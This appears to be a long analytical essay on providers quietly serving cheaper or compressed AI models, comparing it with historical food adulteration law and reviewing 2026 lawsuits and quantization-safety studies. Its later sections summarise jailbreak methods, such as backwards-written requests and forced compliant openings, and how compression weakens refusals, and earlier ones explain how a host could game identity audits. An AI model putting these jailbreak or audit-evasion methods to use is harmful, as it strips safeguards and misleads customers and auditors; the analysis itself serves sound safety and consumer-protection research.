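Refunds for bad answers would need to be implausibly large to deter a provider from switching to a cheaper model. Suppose a provider charges $45 for a programming task that costs it $27.03 with Opus, a margin of 40%. Even if it refunded the full price of every failed task, switching to Sonnet would add $4.95 per task in refunds but save $18.98.

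A refund tied to the model's identity would work much better, because the formula for the largest payment applies to any test and some identity tests separate models far more sharply than quality scores do. The hypothetical host that dilutes 20% of its traffic saves $50,000 a month on bills of $1 million. Suppose an audit catches that much dilution 80% of the time and has a 5% false-alarm rate, so *g* − *h* is 0.75. Customers would need to hold back $50,000/0.75, or about $67,000, until the host passed, which is less than 7% of the bill. False alarms would cost an honest host about $3,300 a month. The host could still shorten the model's reasoning without failing the audit, unless the test also measured effort.

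## Food and drug adulteration, and the law that now applies to AI services

Customers who can't negotiate a contract depend on public law and on whoever tests what they buy, as shoppers in Victorian London did. A grocer could mix roasted chicory into ground coffee and charge the full price, because few customers would taste a moderate amount. A host that answers some requests for an expensive model with a cheap one has the same motive. Britain and the United States took more than a century to bring adulteration under reasonable control, and only some of their methods have counterparts in AI services.

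### Detection and naming

Friedrich Accum, a German chemist working in London, published *A Treatise on Adulterations of Food and Culinary Poisons* in 1820. He described harmless frauds, such as ground peas in coffee, and poisonous ones, such as copper in green sweets and lead in olive oil. His tests were simple enough for readers who knew no chemistry, and he listed merchants whom the authorities had already caught. The book sold a thousand copies in a month and brought him threats. Later that year a librarian at the Royal Institution saw him take pages from one of its journals, and the Institution prosecuted him for stealing paper worth 14 pence. Accum left for Germany, and the campaign against adulteration stalled.

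In 1850 the British government told Parliament, on the advice of leading chemists, that no test could reliably find chicory in coffee. Arthur Hill Hassall, a London doctor, then found chicory in 31 of 34 coffee samples by examining them under a microscope. Fragments of plant tissue survive roasting and grinding, and chicory cells look different from coffee cells. Thomas Wakley, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, published Hassall's findings on dozens of foods between 1851 and 1854. Hassall found alum, which whitens bread, in all 49 loaves he tested. *The Lancet* printed the sellers' names and addresses, including those of sellers whose goods were pure. Honest grocers therefore gained customers from the tests, which honest sellers in Akerlof's used-car market cannot do.

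Detection in AI has improved in a similar way. Cai and colleagues had doubts about it in 2025, but the tests of 2026 were much better. Progress in publicly naming providers has been slower. Artificial Analysis publishes scores for named hosts, but the main studies of resellers withheld the names, so buyers couldn't avoid the worst ones.

The researchers had some reason for caution. Chicory cells don't appear in pure coffee by chance, but a test with a 5% false-alarm rate wrongly flags one honest seller in 20. Publishing only after a second positive test would cut that to one in 400 if the errors were independent. They may not be, because a harmless setting that caused the first alarm would probably cause the second too.

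### Official testers

Confectioners in the 1850s often replaced some of the sugar in their sweets with a cheap white powder such as plaster of Paris. In October 1858 a sweet maker in Bradford sent for some, and a druggist's assistant sold him 12 pounds of arsenic by mistake. About 20 people died and some 200 fell ill. The mistake could happen only because customers had been eating plaster without knowing it. Claude Code had a smaller accident of the same kind in 2026, when a bug in a cost-saving change caused the model to lose earlier information.

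Parliament responded to Bradford with a weak law. The Act of 1860 allowed local authorities to appoint analysts but didn't require it, and few did. A customer who wanted a test had to pay for it, and a seller of harmful food was guilty only if he knew about the harmful ingredient. The Act of 1872 extended the law to drugs and let local officials buy samples themselves.

The Sale of Food and Drugs Act of 1875 finally worked. The Act made it an offence to sell, "to the prejudice of the purchaser", anything "not of the nature, substance, and quality" the purchaser had asked for. Courts later held that a prosecutor didn't have to prove that the seller knew about the defect. An inspector bought the food, told the seller it was for analysis and offered to divide it into three sealed parts. The seller kept one, the public analyst tested another, and the inspector held the third in reserve. If the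 two sides' chemists disagreed, magistrates could send a sample to the government laboratory at Somerset House, which acted as referee.

Lawyers soon tested the wording, and their arguments would reappear in any similar law for AI:

- An innkeeper put up a notice that all his spirits were diluted. In 1878 judges overturned his conviction, because a buyer who knew about the water had suffered no prejudice. The same reasoning would protect a host that openly labels its model as a 4-bit copy.
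- Sellers argued that an inspector who bought milk only to analyse it couldn't have suffered any prejudice either. Parliament removed that defence in 1879. Without a similar rule, an AI provider could argue that an auditor's purchases don't count.
- A shopkeeper escaped conviction by showing a written warranty from the supplier, provided he had no reason to doubt it and had sold the goods unchanged. An honest gateway that passes on a bad host's answers would need the same protection. It would also have a reason to demand warranties from its hosts.

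About a fifth of the samples that analysts tested in the late 1870s failed, compared with about a tenth by the end of the century. Inspectors chose what to sample, so these figures don't measure the whole market, and cheats may have moved to methods that analysts couldn't yet detect. But the decline fits other evidence from the period, and crude poisons largely disappeared from sweets and pickles.

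AI services have no public analyst and no referee. Government institutes test advanced models for dangerous abilities, but none is responsible for checking whether customers receive the model on sale. Cost is a poor reason for this gap. Fang and colleagues' audit of GPT-6 Astra costs $0.67, so monthly audits of 1,000 endpoints at that price would cost about $8,000 a year in requests. Salaries, new test questions and legal disputes would cost far more, but a public analyst's office had such expenses too.

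### What a name has to mean

An analyst needs a definition of jam to decide whether a product is jam. The US Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned adulterated and misbranded goods from trade between states, and for drugs Congress could use an existing definition. A medicine sold under a name listed in the United States Pharmacopeia, a reference book that doctors and pharmacists maintained, had to meet the book's standards for strength and purity, as measured by its tests. A maker could use a different standard if the label plainly stated it.

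Food had no such book, and a mixture could escape the law if its maker gave it a distinctive name. A spread called Bred Spred, for example, looked like jam but contained much less fruit. The government seized some and lost in court in 1931, because it was not labeled as jam.

Definitions mattered even more in 1937, when Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people. Its maker had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, without testing the product for safety, which the law did not require. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize it only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. The agency would have had no legal grounds if the company had called it a "solution".

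Congress replaced the law in 1938, and the new one let the FDA write standards of identity, which are legal recipes for foods sold under common names. Jam made from most fruits must have at least 45 parts fruit to 55 parts sugar or other sweetener. Peanut butter must be at least 90% peanuts. A maker could still sell something cheaper under an honest label. In 1951 the Supreme Court allowed a spread with only 25% fruit to stay on sale because its label read "imitation jam".

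These recipes have drawbacks. Regulators and manufacturers argued for more than ten years over a few percentage points in the required peanut content of peanut butter. Quaker Oats sold farina, a wheat cereal, with added vitamin D. The standard for plain farina allowed no vitamins and the one for enriched farina required several others, so Quaker could use neither name. The Supreme Court upheld these rules in 1943. In 2025 the FDA moved to abolish dozens of standards that it considered obsolete.

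Nobody has written a standard of identity for an AI model, although one could be far more exact than the standard for jam. For an open-weight model, it might specify the hash of the weights, their precision, the chat template, the maximum input and output lengths, and the default reasoning effort. A host that changed any of these could still sell the model but would have to disclose the change, as some hosts on OpenRouter already do for precision.

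Closed models change too often for a regulator to define each release, and fixed definitions would soon block a better model, as they blocked Quaker's farina with added vitamin D. The approach taken for drugs in 1906 suits them better. The developer would write its own specification, which the law would require it to publish and follow. A provider could depart from the specification only if it disclosed that it had done so. A developer could still write a vague specification, but buyers would at least be able to see that it was vague.

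### When sellers learn the test

Chinese milk dealers showed in 2008 how a seller can satisfy a test without supplying what the test is meant to measure. Milk buyers paid for protein, but the usual test measured nitrogen and assumed that all of it came from protein:

protein = 6.38 × nitrogen.

A litre of milk with 32 grams of protein contains about 5 grams of nitrogen. If a dealer replaces a fifth of the milk with water, the nitrogen falls to 4 grams and the protein reading falls to about 26 grams. Melamine, an industrial chemical used in plastics, is two-thirds nitrogen by weight, so adding 1.5 grams of it replaces the missing gram of nitrogen and returns the reading to 32 grams.

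Melamine can cause kidney stones, and infant formula made from the adulterated milk sickened about 300,000 babies and killed six. When inspectors finally looked for melamine, they found it in formula from 22 of 109 companies. Sanlu, the company with the worst contamination, was a well-known brand that had been exempt from routine government inspection. The authorities had been warned in 2007, when melamine in Chinese wheat gluten killed pets in the United States, apparently because someone had used the same trick.

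Several measures of AI quality, such as format checks on tool calls and speed targets, have the same weakness as the nitrogen test. Identity tests can have it too. A provider that obtained the few hundred factual questions used to identify a model could store the right answers, pass the audit and serve a different model for all other requests.

Chemists can keep melamine from inflating a protein reading by separating the protein from the liquid before they measure nitrogen, because the melamine stays in the liquid. Recomputing an answer with the agreed weights is a similar improvement because it checks the computation directly. An auditor who sees only text can at least run checks the provider has no reason to expect, such as measuring answer length or testing recall of an early detail.

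### False records and disputed tests

Regulators approve generic drugs, copies of medicines whose patents have expired, largely on data that the manufacturer supplies. In 2004 Dinesh Thakur, a manager at the Indian company Ranbaxy, found that the company had invented data for many of its products. Drug makers must store samples and test them at intervals of several months to show that the medicine lasts. Ranbaxy had run some of those tests within days of each other and reported dates months apart. The journalist Katherine Eban reported that staff had also crushed brand-name drugs into capsules and tested those instead of Ranbaxy's own drugs. In 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, and the company agreed to pay $500 million.

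The drug maker's use of the capsules resembles giving a known tester a better model. The false dates came to light because Thakur could see the company's records, and outside tests of finished tablets might have missed them. AI companies also ask customers to rely on internal evaluations, and no inspector has a general right to examine the routing settings behind them. However, a whistleblower may have a financial reason to come forward. The US False Claims Act rewards people who expose fraud against the government, and Thakur received about $48 million of the settlement under it. An engineer with proof that a company knowingly sold a federal agency a degraded AI service could probably bring the same kind of claim.

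Independent testers can also be wrong, even when they expose a real problem. In a 2019 petition, Valisure, a laboratory and pharmacy in Connecticut, reported that tablets of the heartburn drug ranitidine (Zantac) contained more than 3 million nanograms of NDMA, a probable carcinogen. The FDA's limit is 96 nanograms a day. Valisure's standard method had heated the samples to 130°C, and the FDA concluded that the heat had created most of the NDMA. With a gentler method, the agency found amounts thousands of times smaller, although some tablets still exceeded the limit. It later found that NDMA levels in ranitidine rise during storage, and in April 2020 it asked manufacturers to withdraw the drug.

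Zhang and colleagues matched two resellers' GPT-5 to a far smaller model. That match is improbable, but this may be a similar case, in which the test identified the wrong model but correctly detected a difference. With ranitidine, the FDA could repeat the test by another method and order companies to supply their own results. When an AI audit is disputed, the provider and its accuser can only publish competing claims.

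### Deceptive claims in American law

No US statute deals specifically with quietly degraded AI, but general consumer law covers much of it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably and if it matters to their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove intent. A reseller that sells a small Qwen model as GPT-4o mini makes a false claim about what the customer is paying for, which is an easy case once someone has proved the swap. Shortening a model's reasoning is harder to challenge, because few companies promise a particular amount of it.

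Earlier cases about other products suggest how the law might treat hidden limits. AT&T sold "unlimited" mobile data, then drastically slowed some customers' connections after they had used as little as 2 gigabytes in a month. In 2019 it paid $60 million to settle the FTC's claim that it had not told customers clearly enough about the slowdowns. The FTC has also acted against exaggerated claims about AI. In 2025 it accused Workado of advertising 98% accuracy for a tool that detects AI-written text, although a test on general writing had found the tool to be 53% accurate.

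Apple's slowing of older iPhones is an even closer parallel. In 2017 it updated their software to stop worn batteries from making them shut down, and the update slowed the phones during demanding tasks. Apple had a genuine engineering reason, but it hadn't explained the slowdown to customers. It paid a €25 million fine in France, $113 million to a group of US states, and at least $310 million to settle US class actions. A genuine technical reason may therefore not protect an AI company that lowers quality without telling its customers.

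Penalties in the United States are uneven. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2021, the FTC has had no quick way to recover customers' money in court for a first deception of this kind. Repayment alone is also a weak deterrent when few cheats get caught. Suppose the hypothetical host that dilutes a fifth of its traffic charges $10 per million tokens, and that the cheaper variant would have sold openly for $6. Customers overpay by $80,000 a month and the host saves $50,000. If repayment were its only risk, cheating would be profitable unless the chance of having to repay exceeded 62.5%. Triple damages, which the False Claims Act allows, would lower that threshold to about 21%.

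### European rules on changed services

European Union law deals more directly with a service that gets worse after the sale. Directive 2019/770, which has applied since 2022, covers digital services sold to consumers. A service must match its contract and offer the quality and performance that consumers can reasonably expect, given the seller's advertising. If a feature falls short of those expectations, the seller must specifically tell the customer, who must separately accept the shortfall. Anthropic first disclosed the hidden limits on Fable 5 in a paragraph of a 319-page system card, which would hardly meet that requirement. However, the directive doesn't protect businesses, and most of the people those limits affected were probably researchers at companies.

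The seller of a subscription is responsible for its quality throughout the contract. If a fault becomes apparent during that time, the seller has to prove that the service met the standard. This matters for AI because customers have only the model's answers, not the provider's records. The customer still has to identify a fault, and a general feeling that the model has become lazy may not be enough.

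A seller may change a continuing service beyond what is needed to keep it up to standard only if the contract gives a valid reason, the change costs the customer nothing and the seller explains it clearly. If the change harms the customer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the seller must give reasonable advance notice, and the customer can leave without charge within 30 days. The right to leave doesn't apply if the customer can keep the old version for free.

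In 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort, announced the change inside the program and let users switch back, so it probably met these conditions. OpenAI's cut to the Codex context limit that year looks more doubtful, because OpenAI announced it afterward and users couldn't restore the old limit. OpenAI might answer that the loss was minor for most people, or that it was correcting an error.

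Individual claims are hardly worth bringing. If a fault lowers the value of a €20 monthly subscription by 10% for half a month, the customer is owed €1. Another EU directive lets approved consumer groups sue on behalf of everyone affected, and 10 million subscribers with the same fault would be owed €10 million. The group would still have to show that the service had got worse, so its case would depend on the tests and their error rates.

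### Lawsuits over AI subscriptions

American subscribers began suing over reduced AI services in 2026. The case that has gone furthest is about how much usage subscribers get. Karl Kahn, a Claude subscriber in Washington, sued Anthropic in June over its claim that its two Max plans gave "5x or 20x more usage" than the Pro plan. His *Complaint for Damages, Restitution, and Equitable Relief* (2026) relies on July 2025 emails in which Anthropic estimated how many hours a week most subscribers could use the Sonnet 4 model.

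| Plan | Monthly price | Advertised usage | Weekly hours in the emails | Multiple of Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $17–20 | – | 40–80 | 1 |
| Max 5x | $100 | 5 times Pro | 140–280 | 3.5 |
| Max 20x | $200 | 20 times Pro | 240–480 | 6 |

By these estimates, the most expensive plan cost twice as much as the middle one and gave about 1.7 times the hours. Each subscriber received only the email for their own plan, so none of them could compare the plans alone. Customers of a diluted service have the same problem, since each sees only a few answers and the pattern appears only when someone combines answers from different customers.

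Anthropic replied that the multiples applied to each five-hour session and that its website explained this. Judge Alex Tse found the advertising "plausibly misleading" in his *Order on Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, November 6, 2026). He reasoned that customers pay by the month, so they could reasonably expect five or 20 times as much usage in a month. He also observed that the explanation was "two hyperlinks away from the primary sales pages" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*). At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so Anthropic may still win.

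Two other parts of the ruling are relevant to degraded quality. Tse rejected Anthropic's argument that California's main consumer statute doesn't cover Claude subscriptions because they are neither goods nor services. According to Constantin, Tse also rejected the claim that Anthropic had acted unfairly by tightening usage limits during billing periods, but allowed claims of breach of contract and negligent misrepresentation over the advertised multiples to go ahead. Customers who could point to a specific number the company had promised were therefore in a much better position than those who objected only to a change.

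A suit against Perplexity, which sells an AI search service, comes closer to quiet degradation. According to Daily Journal's *Perplexity sued over alleged cuts to premium AI subscription benefits* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that the company sharply reduced access to its Deep Research feature for customers on the $20 plan, and that it rerouted questions to less capable models without adequate disclosure. Konnath (2026), in *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim*, adds that the two plaintiffs object to cuts made midway through fixed terms. That may help them, because a customer who has paid for a fixed term can't simply leave when the service changes. The plaintiffs will need Perplexity's routing records to prove the rerouting claim.

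A third suit alleges that four companies reduced the value of subscriptions by coordinating a slowdown in AI development (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). The suit concerns how fast models improve, so even a win would do little for customers who received a weaker model than they bought. By early December 2026, no regulator appeared to have brought a case over a secretly weakened language model.

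Lawsuits over quality will be harder to win than Kahn's, in which everyone who bought a Max plan saw the same promise and the hours are in writing. Anthropic's routing fault in 2025 affected users so unevenly that a court might decide their claims don't belong in one case. Plaintiffs could avoid this by arguing that every customer paid for full quality and that the service was worth less to all of them. Many companies also require customers to take disputes to private arbitration one at a time. Kahn could file a class action partly because Anthropic's consumer terms send disputes to the courts in San Francisco.

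### Where the comparison with food breaks down

Three chemists can test milk from the same sealed jar in turn. A customer can save an AI answer, but it is only one random sample of the service's output, and the referee can't collect another from that version of the service if the provider has since changed it.

One suspicious answer is also weaker evidence of substitution than one loaf containing alum is of adulteration. Suppose one endpoint in 20 serves a substitute model, and that 70% of the substitute's replies look wrong for the advertised model, as do 5% of the genuine model's. After one suspicious reply, the chance that the endpoint is serving a substitute is only 42%. After three in a row, it is above 99%, if the replies are independent. A law for AI services would therefore have to accept a batch of answers as the sample and set a minimum size for it.

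Random variation alone doesn't invalidate the comparison, because milk varies too. The fat content of genuine milk depends on the breed, the feed and the season, and analysts disagreed for decades about how thin genuine milk could be. From 1901, British courts presumed that milk with less than 3% fat wasn't genuine unless the seller proved otherwise. A farmer could do so by having the cows milked in front of an official, a defence known as the "appeal to the cow". This provided a genuine sample to compare with the milk sold, as a reference model does in an AI audit.

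Any fixed threshold also permits some cheating. A farmer whose cows gave milk with 3.6% fat could skim off a sixth of the fat and still be within the law. Similarly, a host can degrade a model slightly and still pass Moonshot's test of tool calls, because the pass mark is a little below the score of Moonshot's own endpoint.

The harder problem is that an AI provider can treat each customer differently, giving one the genuine model and another a substitute at the same moment. When a dairyman watered a churn, everyone served from it got watered milk, so an inspector's sample was a fair guide to what other customers were drinking. Shopkeepers did learn to recognise inspectors, who began sending deputies instead. A public analyst who bought access to an AI service anonymously would learn what new customers get at that hour, but not necessarily what a hospital with a three-year contract gets.

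Unlike a dairy, an AI provider can keep an exact record of how it produced each answer. The three sealed parts of 1875 could therefore be adapted to AI services. The customer would keep the text of the request and answer. The provider would keep a log entry with the settings, the random seed, the token count, and hashes of the text and the model weights. An outside body would hold a daily hash of the whole log, so the provider couldn't rewrite it later. At 1,000 bytes an entry, the invented host with 24 million requests a month would need only about 24 gigabytes a month. The log would contain no readable conversations, which removes most of the privacy problem.

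A log isn't enough, because a provider could falsify it, as Ranbaxy did when it invented dates. The provider could record the hash of the genuine model next to an answer from a cheaper one. The referee would have to recompute a random sample of entries, using the recorded seed and the texts that customers handed over. For a closed model, the referee would have to do this on the provider's premises with the provider's weights, much as drug inspectors visit factories. The American and European rules described here don't require a provider to keep such a log or admit such a referee.

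Political pressure for a law may also be weaker, because a worse summary or a buggy program seldom causes a scandal on the scale of the Bradford poisoning, which led to the Act of 1860, or Elixir Sulfanilamide, which led to the American law of 1938. But governments have had other reasons to test goods. In 1842 Britain set up a laboratory to catch adulterated tobacco, because the Treasury lost duty on every pound of leaf that manufacturers replaced with something cheaper. That laboratory later became the referee in food cases. Governments now buy AI services, so they again have their own money at stake.

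## Whether safety behaviour erodes with quality

Quiet degradation mostly resembles the harmless frauds on Accum's list, because customers pay for good answers and get worse ones. But the same cost-cutting could weaken a model's safety behaviour, meaning its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, tell the truth and avoid stereotypes. Compression could damage this behaviour directly. A router could send requests to a model with different safety training. A provider could also spend less on the classifiers, monitoring and reasoning that stop harmful answers when training doesn't.

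### Refusals after 4-bit compression

Researchers measure refusals by sending a model a list of harmful requests and counting how often it helps. Many of these requests are jailbreaks, prompts worded to get round safety training.

Compressing Llama-2-7B to 4 bits with AWQ, a common method, raised the share of harmful requests it helped with by about 13 percentage points. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most alarming results, with 0.3% at full precision and 42.4% after compression. But the compressed model was run with sampling settings that tend to weaken refusals, and under such settings the original already helped with 29.8%.

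The other methods in the paper retrain the model on sample text while compressing it. After retraining on ten harmless samples, the 4-bit copies of Llama helped with 17% to 42% of harmful requests and the 8-bit copies with 15% to 42%. Since precision made little difference, the retraining probably caused most of the loss of safety. After retraining on harmful samples, the rate reached 85%.

No compression method is safest for every model. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,067 sensitive questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered 93.1% safely at full precision, 93.3% when compressed to 4 bits with the QUIK method, and 84.4% when compressed to 4 bits with QUIP#. For Mistral-7B, QUIK was the worst of the three 4-bit methods, lowering the score from 84.8% to 76.4%. The damage was clearer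 at 2 bits. Human raters judged 13.5% of a 2-bit Llama's answers unsafe, compared with 7.4% for the original, and another 6.3% of the 2-bit model's answers were gibberish or repetition.

Ordinary quality tests can miss such damage. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of model and format. In nine of them, quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, while refusals fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, another 4-bit method. The three largest falls were in models with fewer than 3 billion weights. The main quality score measured only how closely an answer resembled a reference text, so it may have missed losses that customers would notice.

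*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) helps explain why these studies disagree. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5-3B instead produced harmful text more often at 4 bits (24.2% of the time, against 18.0% at full precision) when Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer. A third model showed no significant change.

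Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have these effects. Shuffled or random errors had almost no effect on average. Kaya also tried "mirrored" errors, which reverse the sign of each rounding error. If rounding turns a weight of 0.234 into 0.2, the error is −0.034, and the mirrored copy uses 0.268 instead. Mirrored errors pushed both models in the opposite direction from the real ones, though neither result was significant on its own. Errors half the normal size made Llama 5.8 points less compliant but barely changed how well it predicted ordinary text, a standard check on compressed models.

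The effect therefore depends on the exact pattern of rounding errors, and testing one 4-bit copy does not reliably predict how another will behave. The refusal rate of Kadadekar's AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B was 23 percentage points lower than the original's. Kaya's AWQ copy of the same model showed no significant change, although the two studies used different requests.

### Eight-bit formats and larger models

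At 8 bits, most experiments found little or no loss. Kaya's main 8-bit copies all stayed within 1.3 points of their originals. The verdict on 3% to 10% of requests flipped between harmful and harmless, but the flips in each direction nearly cancelled out. Kadadekar found changes of at most 2.6 points in the 8-bit copies of four models. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. With FP8, an 8-bit format, the success rate of one set of attacks stayed within 0.3 points of the original for all three.

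There were exceptions. On another of Al Hakim and colleagues' tests, FP8 raised Gemma-7B's rate of harmful answers from 5.4% to 7.7%. One 8-bit method also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's share of safe answers in Arabic from 31.9% to 26.5%, though GPTQ at 4 bits lowered it to 15.3%. Chen and colleagues' 8-bit AWQ copy of Llama helped with 39.1% of harmful requests, almost as many as the 4-bit copy. Rounding is unlikely to explain this, since the steps at 8 bits are about sixteen times finer than at 4 bits. The paper also gives two different figures for the 8-bit AWQ copy of Gemma, so its Llama result deserves less weight than the others.

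Nearly all these experiments used models with at most 8 billion weights, far smaller than the ones that providers have most reason to compress. An exception is Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers an open-weight model with 501 billion weights. Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests at 16 bits, 89.7% at 8 bits and 88.5% at 4 bits. It complied with about 82% of harmless requests at every precision. However, Reflection was testing its own product. Its 4-bit release also compresses only the model's experts, so a host that makes its own 4-bit copy can't assume the same result.

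| Study | Model | Measure | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, AWQ | Harmful requests it helped with | 29.8% | 39.1% | 42.4% |
| Kharinaev and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Safe answers | 93.1% | – | 84.4–93.3% |
| Kharinaev and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Safe answers | 84.8% | – | 76.4–83.1% |
| Al Hakim and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Safe answers, English | 83.3% | 82.2–83.1% | 78.7–80.6% |
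| Al Hakim and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Safe answers, Arabic | 31.9% | 26.5–30.4% | 15.3–24.7% |
| Kaya | Llama-3.2-3B | Jailbreaks it complied with | 45.0% | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Kaya | Qwen2.5-3B | Harmful text after a forced start | 18.0% | 18.7% | 24.2% |
| Reflection | Beam, 501 billion weights | Harmful requests refused or redirected | 88.9% | 89.7% | 88.5% |

Al Hakim and colleagues also tried a remedy that keeps the 60% of weights that matter most for safety and fairness at 16 bits and the rest at 4 bits. Llama's share of safe answers in Korean rose from 15% to 66%, far above the original model's. But the average weight then takes 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits. The method therefore saves 30% of the memory instead of 75%, so a provider that compresses a model to save money has little reason to choose it.

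### Truthfulness and stereotypes

Moderate compression seems to have little effect on truthfulness. In *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025), 4-bit copies classified most kinds of statements as true or false about as well as the originals. A 2-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B did up to 40% worse, but the much larger Qwen2-72B outperformed the other models at 2 bits.

The evidence on bias is less clear. Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, compressed Qwen3.6-27B in steps down to about one bit per weight. The model still refused 98% of harmful requests and chose the unbiased answer on about 97% of multiple-choice questions, but it introduced stereotypes in about a quarter of its open-ended answers. Ferrara presents increased bias as the main side effect of quantization. However, an independent judge found stereotypes in 23.8% of answers at about 5 bits and 26.6% at about 1 bit, a gap that chance could easily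 produce with 320 questions. A judge from the same family as the tested model found fewer stereotypes but a steadier rise, from 4.2% to 7.8%. The results better support the finding that refusal and multiple-choice tests miss this kind of bias at any precision.

### Smaller models and different developers

A router that sends a request to a smaller model may also change the safety training behind the answer. Wang's argument about distillation is a reason for concern, since a student model can match its teacher's test scores and still be worse at judging when to decline. Direct comparisons of large and small models from the same family are more reassuring. The table shows scores from *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card for the August 2026 update of its large Sol model and small Luna model. Each score is the share of answers that broke none of OpenAI's content rules, on cases OpenAI chose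 because they were difficult.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant, first version | GPT-5.5 Instant, June version | Sol, August | Luna, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 91.3% | 96.7% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Extremism | 92.5% | 94.3% | 90.6% | 92.5% |
| Sexual content | 83.6% | 97.0% | 91.4% | 97.4% |
| Gore | 60.4% | 82.7% | 76.5% | 86.5% |
| Self-harm, simulated conversations | 83.9% | 96.7% | 90.1% | 91.1% |

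Luna did about as well as Sol or better on all of these. The differences between two versions of GPT-5.5 Instant were mostly larger than those between Sol and Luna. A customer secretly moved from Sol to Luna would lose more in competence than in safety behaviour. On a test of medical work for clinicians, Sol scored 54.0 and Luna 44.1. Such a loss of competence also matters for safety, because a bad medical answer can do harm without breaking any content rule.

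Swapping in another developer's model is riskier than compressing the original. At full precision, the similarly sized Qwen and Llama models tested by Al Hakim and colleagues gave safe answers to 87% and 83% of harmful requests in English, but to 81% and 15% in Korean. A customer who tested only in English would have seen little difference. None of the standard compression methods that produced a usable model changed the share of safe answers by more than 17 percentage points in any of the study's three languages.

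Some routers send requests to a stricter model instead. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2, 2025) announced that sensitive conversations would go to reasoning models. Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the system chose a model for each message and that ChatGPT would name the active one if asked. Users had already spotted a model called "gpt-5-chat-safety", according to The Decoder. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* reports complaints from some users that OpenAI was treating adults like children and lowering the quality of the service.

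By October, OpenAI was changing where it sent messages from users in distress. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) explains that, for users of non-reasoning models or the automatic setting, these messages would go to GPT-5 Instant to provide help more quickly. The company said mental-health experts had guided the updates. Speed matters to someone in distress, but a quick model is probably also cheaper to run, and outsiders could not check whether its answers were as careful.

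### Harmful answers from resellers

Zhang and colleagues also tested safety in their audit of three resellers. They sent harmful requests using four kinds of jailbreak, and an AI judge scored each answer from 0 (a refusal or useless reply) to 1 (fully harmful help). The resellers' scores were sometimes higher and sometimes lower than those of the official services.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the resellers' scores were lower. One jailbreak, which writes the request backwards so that the model has to decode it, scored 0.90 through Google and 0.67 or 0.68 through the resellers. This is weak evidence that the resellers' service was safer, because the same endpoints lost about 47 points on medical questions. A model with less reasoning may have failed to decode the request or give useful instructions.

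For GPT-5 mini, reseller A scored 0.04 on one set of 100 requests, against OpenAI's 0.02, and 0.05 against 0.01 on a second set. The gap on the first set is equivalent to only two more fully harmful answers per 100 requests, which may well be chance. The results are a bigger problem for researchers because, as Zhang and colleagues warn, a jailbreak study done through a reseller could overstate or understate the risk of the official model.

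### Savings on safeguards and reasoning

Safety classifiers cost money on every request they check. *SafeRoute* (2025) presents a router that sends easy inputs to a small classifier and hard ones to a large one. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) describes this as a way to keep accuracy high at lower cost. If a classifier with 1 billion weights checks every request, one with 8 billion checks a tenth of them, and costs are proportional to size, the total is 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.8 units, compared with 8 if the large classifier checked everything. The risk is that harmful requests that look easy will go only to the small classifier and get through. Customers can't see how many do, and a provider can also save money much less carefully by running only the small classifier.

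Moving a request to another model can also change the safeguards around it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), Sol and the mid-sized Terra run with new classifiers that monitor their internal calculations and can stop an answer partway through. The card doesn't list Luna among the models with these classifiers. That may be reasonable, because OpenAI adapts safeguards to what each model can do. The weights of an open-weight model don't include the developer's classifiers, so each host decides which classifiers, if any, to run.

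Cutting reasoning might weaken safety too. OpenAI says reasoning helps its models follow safety rules and resist attempts to bypass them. In Ferrara's tests, reasoning before answering roughly halved the stereotypes in Qwen's answers but made no difference to Gemma's. In its August card, OpenAI partly accounts for this risk by testing safety at the lowest reasoning setting, which is close to what most users get. Testing only at maximum effort could give misleading results about safety at lower settings.

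### Whether buyers would notice

A programmer who would soon notice broken code could use a model with weakened safeguards for years without noticing. The July card estimated that Sol would break OpenAI's harassment rules in about 8.6 of every 100,000 answers. Someone who sends 20 messages a day would see, on average, fewer than one such answer a year, or just over one if the rate doubled. Detecting that doubling in ordinary traffic would take about 270,000 answers before the change and as many after it, by the formula for the size of a quality tracker.

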